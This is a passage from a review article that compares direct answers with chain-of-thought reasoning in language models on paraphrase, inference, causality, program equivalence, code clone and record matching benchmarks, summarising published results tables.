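p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p contains the model's original probabilities for the three labels, and v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the premise. The researchers fitted W and b on a few labelled pairs. With 128 pairs, accuracy rose from 59.4% for the plain answer-first prompt to 68.5%. The same adjustment without v reached 65.4%, so about two thirds of the gain came from correcting the probabilities and one third from the explanation, even though the model wrote the explanation after its verdict.

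### Paraphrase, word sense and inference on PaLM

Wang and colleagues tested more kinds of pair on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They compared direct prompts with reason-first prompts, and also took a vote over 40 reasoning texts for each pair. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a closely related paper by most of the same team, reports matching results for several of the inference datasets.

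| Dataset | Judgement | Direct | Reason-first | 40-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense? | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| MNLI, matched | Inference, three labels | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Inference, three labels | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
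| e-SNLI | Inference, three labels | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | Inference, three labels | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Inference, three labels | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Inference, three labels | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 |

A single reasoning text lowered accuracy in seven of the nine rows. The losses on QQP and MNLI are too large to be sampling noise. With 1,000 pairs from each dataset, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of a little over one point. The loss of 2.4 points on WiC is less certain.

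Reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the first round of ANLI, but this means very little because other prompts reversed the loss. With three solved examples instead of six, reasoning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 71.6%, and with nine, from 69.3% to 72.2%. It also raised accuracy by about two points under two other phrasings of the question.

Reasoning helped on the later rounds of ANLI, where direct answers were right only 55.8% of the time. People wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool language models. Wei and colleagues expected reasoning to be most useful on hard tasks, and this result fits. It also fits the break-even arithmetic in the previous section, since weak direct answers are easier to improve on.

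Voting beat direct answers on RTE, e-SNLI and all three rounds of ANLI, but not on WiC, MNLI or QQP, where it recovered only 3.3 of the 8.5 points lost. The remaining loss suggests that on some of these pairs the model's reasoning usually led to the wrong label, which voting cannot correct.

In the self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues call voting a reliable way to add reasoning to common language tasks. But the only pair datasets in that comparison are ANLI, e-SNLI and RTE, where voting worked. The comparison also favours voting because it uses 40 outputs against a single direct answer. A fairer test would also have combined the answers from many direct prompts. On RTE, voting over 40 reasoning texts per pair raised accuracy by only 1.5 points over one short answer.

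Wang and colleagues repeated two of the pair tasks on a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002. Reasoning lowered accuracy on RTE from 85.2% to 84.1%, and a vote raised it to 85.6%. On the word sense task, reasoning lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 55.5%, a much larger loss than PaLM's, and the vote raised it only to 55.6%.

A comparison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, suggests one reason for such losses. When PaLM had to answer from memory, reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2%. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, reasoning lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 85.4%, although a vote raised it to 90.6%. Reasoning can bring relevant facts into the context, but when a passage already supplies them, it adds only opportunities to misread them. Most sentence pairs are closer to the case with the passage.

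PaLM did far worse when given no solved examples and only the instruction "Let's think step by step". It scored 55.8% on QQP, 54.1% on WiC and 60.0% on matched MNLI. These scores are weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the researchers did not test direct answers without examples. They also noted that the model was less likely to finish with an answer in the required form.

### Could the model have memorised the answers?

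Direct prompting did best on QQP, MNLI and a sentiment dataset. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the questions and answers in these datasets appear often in the training data. The model could then answer from memory, and having to write an explanation would slightly interfere with its recall. They did not test this conjecture, but several other results are relevant to it.

On Ye and Durrett's e-SNLI pairs, reasoning lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 15 points from 56.8% with direct answers, but raised text-davinci-002's from 69.1%. If reasoning did harm by disturbing remembered labels, it should have hurt the model with the more accurate direct answers most. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence against that explanation.

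The conjecture also does not explain why the results differed between datasets. The RTE pairs come from public competitions held between 2005 and 2009, so they were as likely as the MNLI pairs to be in PaLM's training data, and PaLM's direct accuracy was similar on both. Yet voting was more accurate than direct answers on RTE but not on MNLI. On WiC, PaLM's direct accuracy was 67.6%, which gives little sign that it had memorised the labels, and voting was still slightly less accurate than direct answers.

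Newly written pairs offer a better test. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) built new inference pairs by hand from sentences on web pages. A model may have seen some of the sentences, but it could not have seen the labels. On one group of these pairs, asking gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step cut its accuracy from 53% to 7%. Reasoning can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the model has no memorised answers for it to disrupt.

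Memorisation may still contribute to the results on QQP and MNLI. Researchers could test this by writing new pairs of the same kind after the model's training and checking whether reasoning hurts performance less on them.

### The wording of the example explanations

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that some of the losses came from the explanations in the prompts. They kept the solved examples the same and replaced one handwritten explanation at a time with one that PaLM had generated. For each example, they sampled 1,024 explanations and kept only those that led to the correct answer. Accuracy varied substantially between prompts that differed in a single explanation, and the generated explanations often worked better than the handwritten ones.

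It is hard to tell in advance which explanation will work. For a premise about smiling children and the hypothesis that they are frowning, the human-written explanation was that nobody can smile and frown at the same time. One of PaLM's alternatives was "Smiling and waving is not frowning." Both are sensible, and neither looks obviously better.

The effect was largest on word sense. In one variant, the researchers replaced every explanation in the prompt with a generated one, repeated this for many different prompts, and took a vote over the resulting answers. The table compares this variant with the other methods.

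| WiC accuracy | PaLM-540B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| Reason-first, handwritten explanations | 65.2 | 55.5 |
| Vote, handwritten explanations | 66.9 | 55.6 |
| Vote, one explanation replaced per prompt | 65.2 | 57.4 |
| Vote, all explanations replaced | 70.8 | 67.6 |

For GPT-3, changing the explanations turned a loss of 10 points into a gain of 2.1. Voting alone cannot explain this, because voting with the handwritten explanations made almost no difference.

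The handwritten explanations for WiC were short and similar. Where the senses differed, each gave one meaning for the first use and another for the second. Wang and colleagues observed that a model tends to copy such a pattern in its own reasoning. This pattern might cause errors, because separately written definitions of the same sense will rarely match word for word, and the model may mistake different wording for different meaning. This is only a guess, since the paper does not report accuracy separately for matching and non-matching senses.

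Rewording helped less on the other datasets. When the researchers replaced one explanation per prompt and took a vote, accuracy on QQP reached 81.2%, above the 78.9% from an ordinary vote but below the 84.1% from direct answers. On matched MNLI, the same method scored 78.8%, slightly worse than an ordinary vote. So poor examples explain much of the loss on word sense, but they have not been shown to explain the losses on paraphrase and MNLI.

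This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that uses only one reason-first prompt. A low score may mean that reasoning does not suit the task, or only that the examples taught the model a bad way to reason about it.

### When one kind of error replaces another

Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of reasoning on each label. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one event in a text caused another, and reported accuracy separately for causal and non-causal pairs. In one example, a food company suspends a worker, who returns with a gun and shoots several people. The model has to judge whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, and the correct answer is yes.

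The table shows results for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine, a dataset of such event pairs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the average of the two before it, so it gives both labels equal weight.

| Prompt | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 74.4 | 67.7 | 71.1 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 32.8 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
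| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, labels only | 92.8 | 38.2 | 65.5 |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 97.1 | 41.1 | 69.1 |
| 4 causal and 8 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 76.8 | 62.4 | 69.6 |

With six worked examples, the model correctly identified almost every causal pair, but its false positive rate rose from 32% to 59%. The average of its accuracies on causal and non-causal pairs fell by only two points. The model had become much more likely to answer yes, but it could tell the two kinds of pair apart about as well as before.

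Examples with only labels, in the same proportions, produced nearly the same shift, so the reasoning text was not its main cause. Adding reasoning to these examples raised accuracy on both kinds of pair by three or four points. Adding more non-causal examples reversed most of the shift. Gao and colleagues also found that the model wrote worse reasoning for non-causal pairs than for causal ones. They suggest that in ordinary text, people often write that one thing led to another but rarely that two events were unrelated, so models have less text about non-causal pairs to learn from.

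The shift lowered overall accuracy on this dataset from 68.9% to 50.1%, and precision from 33% to about a quarter, because fewer than a fifth of the pairs are causal. A similar shift helped on e-CARE, which has equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. When answering directly, the model said yes too rarely, and its accuracy was 41.0% on causal pairs and 86.4% on non-causal ones. Six worked examples changed these to 84.6% and 51.1%, and raised overall accuracy from 63.7% to 67.8%. Examples with only labels raised it slightly more, to 69.6%.

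Step-by-step prompting without examples lowered accuracy to below 50% on both kinds of EventStoryLine pair, which is worse than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning. Some outputs may also have lacked a clear yes or no, since a model that always gave one would have to be systematically wrong to score below 50% on both labels.

Rewording the question also shifted the errors. When a direct prompt used the phrase "give rise to", accuracy was 90.8% on causal pairs and 53.7% on non-causal pairs. A change of this size therefore does not by itself show that a model has reasoned differently about the events.

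Basmov and colleagues found a shift towards caution. Their pairs test inferences that most people find trivial, and human annotators agreed with the intended labels about 98% of the time. The model had to decide whether the second text was true, false or neutral given the first. They built several kinds of pair:

- In pronoun pairs, a vague word replaces a specific one. If a princess has given birth, it follows that someone has given birth.
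- In term pairs, a broader or narrower term replaces another. Planting blue and purple pansies means planting pansies, but making a dress does not mean making a long dress.
- In adverb pairs, a word such as "allegedly" makes the premise uncertain. If people were allegedly living in a house, it does not follow that they were living there.

The researchers also placed the premises inside longer sentences. A phrase such as "she realised that" leaves the correct label unchanged, while "I hope that" makes it neutral. The table shows gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy, rounded to whole percentages.

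| Pairs | Correct label | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | True | 53 | 7 |
| Term, valid | True | 43 | 44 |
| Pronoun, after "realised" | True | 72 | 8 |
| Term, valid, after "realised" | True | 56 | 26 |
| Term, invalid | Neutral | 42 | 53 |
| Adverb | Neutral | 9 | 47 |
| Term, invalid, after "realised" | Neutral | 29 | 56 |
| Adverb, after "realised" | Neutral | 8 | 52 |
| Pronoun, after "hope" | Neutral | 40 | 99 |
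| Term, valid, after "hope" | Neutral | 30 | 78 |
| Term, invalid, after "hope" | Neutral | 22 | 58 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on every group where the correct label was "neutral" and lowered it on three of the four groups where the correct label was "true". The model also wrongly answered "neutral" to 90% of the plain pronoun pairs, so its 99% accuracy on pronouns after "hope" may not reflect real understanding.

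The average over all 11 groups rises from 37% to 48%, largely because seven of them have neutral as the correct label. If the true and neutral groups count equally, the average rises only from 41% to 42%. A researcher with a different mix of labels could have reported a large gain or a large loss from the same behaviour.

The reasoning texts suggest why the model was cautious. In one pair, a deputy headmaster tells a student to remove her crucifix, and the hypothesis is that he told her to do something. The model wrote that the hypothesis did not specify what he told her to do. It then tested whether the first text followed from the hypothesis, which is the wrong way round, and answered "neutral". The hypotheses in pronoun pairs are vague by design, and the model treated this vagueness as missing information.

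Basmov and colleagues checked 55 reasoning texts by hand. In 51% of cases both the explanation and the verdict were wrong, in 24% both were right, and in another 24% only the verdict was right. About half of the correct verdicts therefore came with a wrong explanation. In one example, the premise was that every alien had reportedly used some quarters, and the hypothesis was that every alien had used coins. The model correctly answered "neutral", but its explanation was that the hypothesis did not specify the type of coin. The correct explanation is that a report may be false.

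These results come from a single run of one model, and later models may not share the weakness. Without written reasoning, two 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored 84% and 100% on the plain pronoun pairs, but only 70% and 38% on the adverb pairs. The researchers did not test GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning.

Worked examples in the causality study made a model more likely to answer "yes", and step-by-step reasoning in the inference study made a model more likely to answer "neutral". The direction of the shift evidently depends on the model, the task and the prompt. A shift toward caution could benefit an application that mainly needs to avoid false positives, even if overall accuracy stays the same, but it would hurt one that needs to catch every match.

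### What the wider comparison from 2025 adds

The review by Sprague and colleagues helps to show whether the early results were peculiar to a few prompts. It found that written reasoning brought an average gain of only 0.7 points outside symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. When a paper had tried several prompts, the reviewers compared the best reasoning prompt with the best direct one, so poor wording alone is unlikely to explain the small gain. They left out voting and models fine-tuned to reason, so the average describes single reasoning texts from prompted models.

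They also ran experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models. Most of the datasets they discuss use single questions rather than pairs. Reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. It made little or no difference on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Two logic datasets, FOLIO and ContextHub, are the closest to pair judgements, because the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules. ContextHub showed moderate gains. But these items resemble logic puzzles more than everyday inference, and they don't test paraphrase or word sense.

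Some gains did appear outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues tested each of the 14 models on 13 datasets covering knowledge, commonsense and less formal reasoning, and 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit. However, 26 of these were on two broad exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where reasoning mainly helped with mathematical questions. On MMLU, questions with an equals sign in the question or the output accounted for up to 95% of the gain. Another 16 were on StrategyQA and MuSR, which were designed to require several steps.

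Another experiment tested which part of the reasoning was useful. On mathematics and logic problems, the models wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program. They then either gave the answer directly from the plan, worked through it in writing, or passed it to an external program to execute. For many datasets and models, having a plan did not account for most of the improvement. Working through the steps in writing helped more, and using the external program usually worked best.

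This suggests that written reasoning is more likely to help when a comparison involves distinct steps, such as converting units before comparing two measurements, though ordinary software may handle such cases better. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing usually involves no such steps, which fits the losses on QQP.

Commitment Bank, the inference dataset that was an exception in the review, fits this explanation less easily. Its items ask whether a speaker is committed to a claim inside a longer sentence, for example after "think" or "know". They resemble the pairs in which Basmov and colleagues placed a premise after "hope" or "realised". In their study, reasoning greatly improved accuracy where the surrounding phrase cancelled the inference, but reduced it in most groups where the inference still held. The gain on Commitment Bank could therefore reflect better judgement about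 such sentences or a shift towards labels that were common in the test. Reporting accuracy for each label, rather than only an overall score, could distinguish between these explanations.

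## Benchmarks that match programs and records

Of the tasks described earlier, program equivalence seemed among the most likely to benefit from written reasoning, because it can require tracing many steps. Database records are more like ordinary sentences than programs are, but they are divided into fields, such as a name or an identity number, that a model can compare one at a time.

### How EquiBench gets its labels

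Li and colleagues generated EquiBench's 2,400 program pairs automatically, so the method used to generate each pair determines its label. Each of the six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Three categories are in Python, and the others are in C, CUDA (a language for programming graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly (a processor's basic instructions).

| Programs | Source of equivalent pairs | Source of inequivalent pairs | Average length in lines |
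|---|---|---|---|
| C | A tool removes code that has no effect | The tool removes code that has an effect | 541 |
| CUDA | A compiler writes one calculation in two ways | Two different calculations | 437 |
| Assembly | An optimiser rewrites a program and proves that the result is the same | The rewritten program fails a test | 14 |
| Python (three categories) | Correct contest solutions with different algorithms, renamed variables or both | A correct solution and a wrong one | 35 to 82 |

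In one C example, the first program runs a certain line only if two separate variables have the same memory address, which they never do. The second program always runs that line, which changes a stored value, so the two programs are not equivalent. To judge this pair correctly, a model has to work out that the condition can never be true. In an assembly example, one program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop and the other does it with a single instruction.

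The Python labels depend on the contest's tests, which may miss a bug, so they are less certain than the assembly labels, which are based on proofs.

### Prompted reasoning and reasoning models

The standard EquiBench prompt defines equivalence and tells the model to output only yes or no. Li and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt on four models, with and without four solved examples.

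| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, 4 examples | Reasoning, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| o1-mini | 71.5 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

Reasoning lowered the scores of the first three models whether or not they saw examples. The drops are small, and each score, measured on 2,400 pairs, has a standard error of about one point, so the evidence that reasoning didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The fourth model, o1-mini, already reasons before it answers, which would explain why asking it to reason made almost no difference.

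Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 (73.5%) and o3-mini (78.0%), did much better than the best model without such training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65.6%). But QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored only 60.3%, below the 63.8% of Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model not trained to reason.

These scores do not isolate the effect of written reasoning. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. But R1 had extra training, much of it on mathematics and code, so its 8.5-point lead combines the effects of that training and of the text it writes before answering. Separating the two would require testing R1 with its reasoning turned off. OpenAI has not disclosed what o3-mini was built from, so it has no known counterpart for a similar comparison.

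The gains by category give another reason for caution. On pairs that differ only in variable names, R1 scored 91.5% and V3 scored 83.5%, a gain about as large as the average. That gain should have been close to zero if R1 did better only because it could trace programs step by step. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.2% on the same pairs with a direct answer. On the C programs, which need careful tracing, R1 scored 52.2%, which was higher than V3's 41.0% but only about the level of guessing. Of the 17 models, only o3-mini was well above chance there, at 68.8%.

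### A bias towards "not equivalent"

On CUDA and assembly, the models were much better at recognising inequivalent pairs than equivalent ones. The table gives the percentage of each kind that they labelled correctly.

| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, inequivalent | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, inequivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 93.0 | 44.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 94.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 |
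| o1-mini | 2.5 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 98.5 |
| o3-mini | 27.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 99.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the bias to how different the equivalent programs look after a compiler or optimiser has restructured them. The inequivalent programs in the CUDA pairs perform different calculations, so they probably look different too. A model that answered "not equivalent" whenever two programs looked different would therefore get most of the inequivalent pairs right and most of the equivalent ones wrong. This is close to what o1-mini did, even though it reasons before answering.

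R1 was more accurate than V3 on both labels in both categories. It was therefore better at telling the pairs apart, and its lead did not come just from answering yes more often, as some of the gains on sentence pairs did. Even so, it identified only 28% of the equivalent CUDA pairs, with a false positive rate of 6%.

A correct verdict can also rest on an incomplete check. o3-mini correctly recognised that two CUDA programs performed the same matrix multiplication, although one of them first copied part of the data into faster memory. Li and colleagues then tested two altered versions of that program, each missing one of its two commands that make parallel threads wait for one another. Either change lets some threads read or overwrite data too early, but o3-mini called the programs equivalent both times.

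### Small edits that break a program

EquiBench's models all date from January 2025 or earlier. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) tested some newer models on a similar task in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. Their benchmark, CETBench, starts from pairs of Python contest solutions. The two programs may be identical, correct but different, one correct and one wrong, or solutions to different problems. The researchers then made one to five small edits, such as renaming a variable, swapping two statements or reversing a condition. Either all the edits were meant to preserve what the program does, or at least one was meant to change it, and the researchers checked this by running the contest's tests on the edited programs.

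One prompt asks for only yes or no, and another asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The scores below give equal weight to equivalent and inequivalent pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | Original pairs, direct | Original pairs, reasoning | Edited pairs, direct | Edited pairs, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 88.6 |

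Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on edited pairs by making it miss bugs. When an edit had made two correct but different programs inequivalent, its false positive rate rose from 23% to 52%. Oza and colleagues read 50 of the cases that GPT-4o got right without reasoning and wrong with it. GPT-4o often missed what the edit had changed in the inequivalent pairs, and it mistook harmless edits for meaningful ones in the equivalent pairs. Because the sample includes only cases where reasoning hurt, it doesn't show how often reasoning fails.

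GPT-5.1 improved mainly on equivalent pairs. Its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.5% on pairs that started as identical programs and received harmless edits, and from 54.8% to 62.5% on pairs that started as different solutions to the same problem. It did not produce noticeably more false positives in any group. The same instruction to reason hurt an older model and helped a newer one, although GPT-5-nano, released only months before GPT-5.1, gained nothing. Both GPT-5 models can also do hidden reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt asks for one word, so their "direct" scores may include some reasoning.

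The results for smaller models show why a single average can mislead. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) answered "yes" for almost every pair, including 98% of the original pairs that solved different problems. Reasoning cut that to about 12%, a clear improvement. For Mistral (7 billion parameters), reasoning raised the plain average on edited pairs from 56.6% to 62.1%, but mostly by making the model answer "no" more often, which is the correct answer for three quarters of those pairs. With equal weight on the two labels, its score fell slightly, from 68.3% to 67.2%.

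The model sometimes answered "no" correctly but for the wrong reason. It claimed that two different but equivalent algorithms must behave differently, and missed the edit that had broken one of the programs.

### Code clones in 2023

Code clones are pieces of code that duplicate one another exactly or in part. Programmers look for them because a bug in one copy may also be in the others. The usual classification has four types. Type 1 clones are identical apart from spacing and comments, and type 2 clones also differ in names and fixed values. In type 3 clones, statements have been added, removed or changed. Type 4 clones do the same thing with different code.

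In *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection*, Dou, Shan and colleagues (2023) tested several prompts on Java functions from the BigCloneBench dataset. They used 3,000 pairs of clones, 500 from each of six levels of similarity, and 3,000 pairs that were not clones. The least similar level, labelled "same function only" in the table, combines type 4 clones with the most heavily changed type 3 clones. The last four columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published recall and precision.

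| Prompt | GPT-3.5 recall, renamed copies | GPT-3.5 recall, same function only | GPT-3.5 recall, all clones | GPT-3.5 false positive rate | GPT-4 recall, all clones | GPT-4 false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 57% | 9% | 65% | 3% | 81% | 3% |
| Verdict, then clone type | 98% | 36% | 86% | 26% | 85% | 11% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 91% | 10% | 73% | 5% | 86% | 8% |
| Similar lines, then verdict | 99% | 23% | 83% | 14% | 85% | 9% |
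| Several analyses in one prompt | 95% | 7% | 70% | 2% | 87% | 10% |
| Each analysis in its own prompt | 98% | 39% | 87% | 23% | 87% | 10% |
| Each program described separately | 97% | 19% | 78% | 9% | 84% | 3% |

Asking GPT-3.5 for reasoning raised its recall on renamed copies of code from 57% to 91%, but only from 9% to 10% on clones that are alike only in function. If reasoning helped by letting the model trace what the code does, we would expect the larger gain on the functional clones, because recognising a renamed copy takes almost no tracing.

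A better explanation is that GPT-3.5 misinterpreted the question. One pair consisted of a function that encodes a file and a nearly identical function that decodes one. BigCloneBench counts them as clones because their code has the same structure, but GPT-3.5 classified them as non-clones because they do opposite things. Results from the clone-type prompt support this explanation. That prompt is answer-first, with the type requested only after the verdict, yet recall on renamed copies rose to 98%, presumably because mentioning types 1 to 4 led the model to count structural similarity.

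Much of the extra recall came with more false positives. For GPT-4, asking for reasoning raised recall and the false positive rate by about five points each, so the average of its accuracy on clones and its accuracy on non-clones stayed at about 89%. The researchers present the higher recall as a benefit of chains of thought, but for GPT-4 it looks more like the result of a lower threshold for labeling a pair as clones.

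The prompt with several analyses asked GPT-3.5 for a similarity score, a clone type and detailed reasoning all at once. Its recall was lower than with any of the single-analysis prompts on almost every kind of clone. Dou and colleagues suggest that the analyses interfered with one another. But the model also raised very few false alarms, so it may simply have become stricter about what it counted as a clone. When each analysis had its own prompt and a final prompt combined the results, recall rose to 87%, but the false positive rate rose to 23%. Neither version was clearly better than the simpler reasoning prompt at helping GPT-3.5 tell clones from other pairs.

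### Describing each program before comparing them

The last row of the table comes from a different design with three prompts. With the first prompt, the model describes what one program does. With the second, it describes the other program in a new conversation, so neither description can influence the other. The third prompt contains both programs and both descriptions, and the model answers yes or no.

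For GPT-4, this raised recall from about 81% to 84% with almost no change in the false positive rate. Recall on clones that are alike only in function rose from 15% to 29%. With the other analysis prompts, GPT-4 found slightly more clones overall but produced roughly three times as many false alarms. For GPT-3.5, describing the programs separately raised recall by 13 points and the false positive rate by about five. That trade-off was better than with the clone-type prompt but no better than with listing similar lines.

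Describing each program separately plausibly helps because a model given both at once may slant its descriptions to fit a resemblance or difference between them. The descriptions also state what each program does, which can help when the code looks different. The final prompt still includes the code, so the model can check the descriptions against it.

But the experiment did not test a prompt that described both programs in one conversation before comparing them, so it cannot show whether the separate conversations helped or only the descriptions did. The gain for GPT-4 is also modest, and the evidence comes from one dataset and two models that are now old.

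### What counts as a clone

Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, tested three of the 2023 analysis prompts on five more recent models. They used 1,400 pairs of Java contest solutions and 1,400 pairs from BigCloneBench. Half of each set were clones, and they matched the two sets for how similar the code looked. Their direct prompt asked whether two programs "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs". The table compares the direct prompt with the one that asks for detailed reasoning before the verdict. The BigCloneBench figures are calculated from the published differences between the two sets.

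| F1 | Contest pairs, direct | Contest pairs, reasoning | BigCloneBench, direct | BigCloneBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

For the three OpenAI models, the direct prompt did better on contest pairs and the reasoning prompt did better on BigCloneBench. The definitions in the prompts probably explain this. The direct prompt's criterion, "solve identical problems", is exactly how the contest pairs were labeled, but it is too strict for BigCloneBench, where the encoding and decoding functions would count as clones. The reasoning prompt uses the term "code clones" without defining it. The best evidence comes from o3-mini, which reasons before answering under either prompt. Its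 F1 on BigCloneBench was still 0.22 with the direct prompt and 0.53 with the reasoning prompt, so whether the model reasoned cannot explain the gap.

The experiment has two further problems as a test of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues wanted answers that a program could read, so their prompts pushed the models towards a bare yes or no. As a result, some models may never have written the analysis. The program also discarded more complicated responses, even those with a correct verdict, which could have distorted the scores of models that wrote more.

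The small models' high F1 scores should be read alongside their error rates. On contest pairs, the reasoning prompt raised Llama's recall from 38% to 89%, but also raised its false positive rate from about 2% to 55%. Its F1 improved even though its average accuracy on the two labels fell slightly. Mistral's recall rose from 31% to 94%, while its false positive rate rose only to about 7%.

The choice of dataset also affects how to interpret the 2023 results. GPT-4 found only 15% of the Java clones that were alike only in function, but 72% of the Python ones. Dou and colleagues suggested that this was because Python was simpler and more common in the training data. But their Java pairs came from BigCloneBench and their Python pairs from programming contests. Zhu and colleagues found similar scores on contest pairs in Java, C, C++ and Python, which suggests that the low Java figure was due more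 to BigCloneBench than to the language.

Contest labels treat two correct solutions to a problem as equivalent, but the solutions may behave differently on inputs outside the problem's specification, for example if only one can handle several lines of input. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that hasn't seen the specification can reasonably call such programs different and be marked wrong. CETBench also leaves out the problem descriptions, and its prompt asks whether the outputs match for any input. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent mistakes on different solutions to the same problem could therefore be correct answers to the question it received.

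### Matching records in steps

An obvious way to structure reasoning about database records is to compare their fields before giving a verdict. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* tests this with a model it calls GPT-5.1-mini. As in the camera and phone example earlier, the model lists what matches or differs and then answers yes or no, but between those steps it also picks out the attributes most likely to settle the question, such as the product name. One version puts all three steps in a single prompt, while the other uses a separate prompt for each step and includes the answers from earlier steps.

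The table gives F1, with the average number of tokens per pair in brackets, including both the prompt and the model's output.

| Dataset | Direct | One stepwise prompt | Separate prompts | Direct, 2 examples | One stepwise prompt, 2 examples | Separate prompts, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy (products) | 0.849 (183) | 0.849 (559) | 0.862 (1,499) | 0.900 (485) | 0.895 (868) | 0.878 (1,897) |
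| DBLP-ACM (citations) | 0.949 (146) | 0.929 (506) | 0.948 (1,274) | 0.978 (371) | 0.940 (729) | 0.956 (1,496) |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 0.899 (133) | 0.899 (499) | 0.918 (1,332) | 0.899 (333) | 0.910 (697) | 0.922 (1,333) |
| Walmart-Amazon (electronics) | 0.790 (149) | 0.743 (519) | 0.756 (1,508) | 0.816 (387) | 0.797 (757) | 0.771 (1,748) |
| Amazon-Google (software) | 0.581 (104) | 0.628 (459) | 0.652 (1,245) | 0.678 (249) | 0.721 (604) | 0.672 (1,388) |
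| WDC (products) | 0.798 (326) | 0.831 (695) | 0.815 (2,124) | 0.818 (798) | 0.833 (1,183) | 0.822 (2,154) |

Without examples, at least one stepwise version beat the direct prompt on four of the six datasets. Separate prompts raised the average F1 from 0.811 to 0.825 but used six to twelve times as many tokens. A single stepwise prompt used two to four times as many and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.813. The largest gain was on the software listings, where direct answers were weakest. On the electronics listings, both stepwise versions did worse than the direct prompt.

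Two solved examples helped more than the steps did, raising the average for direct answers to 0.848. With the same examples, the single stepwise prompt averaged 0.849 and the separate prompts 0.837. Direct answers with two examples also beat the separate prompts without examples on five of the six datasets and used far fewer tokens. The researchers suggest that the examples give the model much of the information that the steps would have brought out.

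If so, the steps may have worked partly by showing the model what counts as a match, as the mention of clone types did for code. Two software listings for different editions of one program, for instance, could count as the same product or as two. An example can show the model which answer applies, but a list of the differences doesn't. The study has no repeated runs or error estimates, so differences of one or two points on a single dataset may be due to chance.

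### Sanctions records, where little room is left

Banks have to check their customers against lists of people and companies under sanctions, and the same person often appears on several lists with different spellings. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 labelled pairs of such records from 293 sources. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their identity numbers and fathers' names differ, so they are different people, but an older rule-based program scored the match at 0.98 out of 1.

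| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 97.8 | 98.5 |
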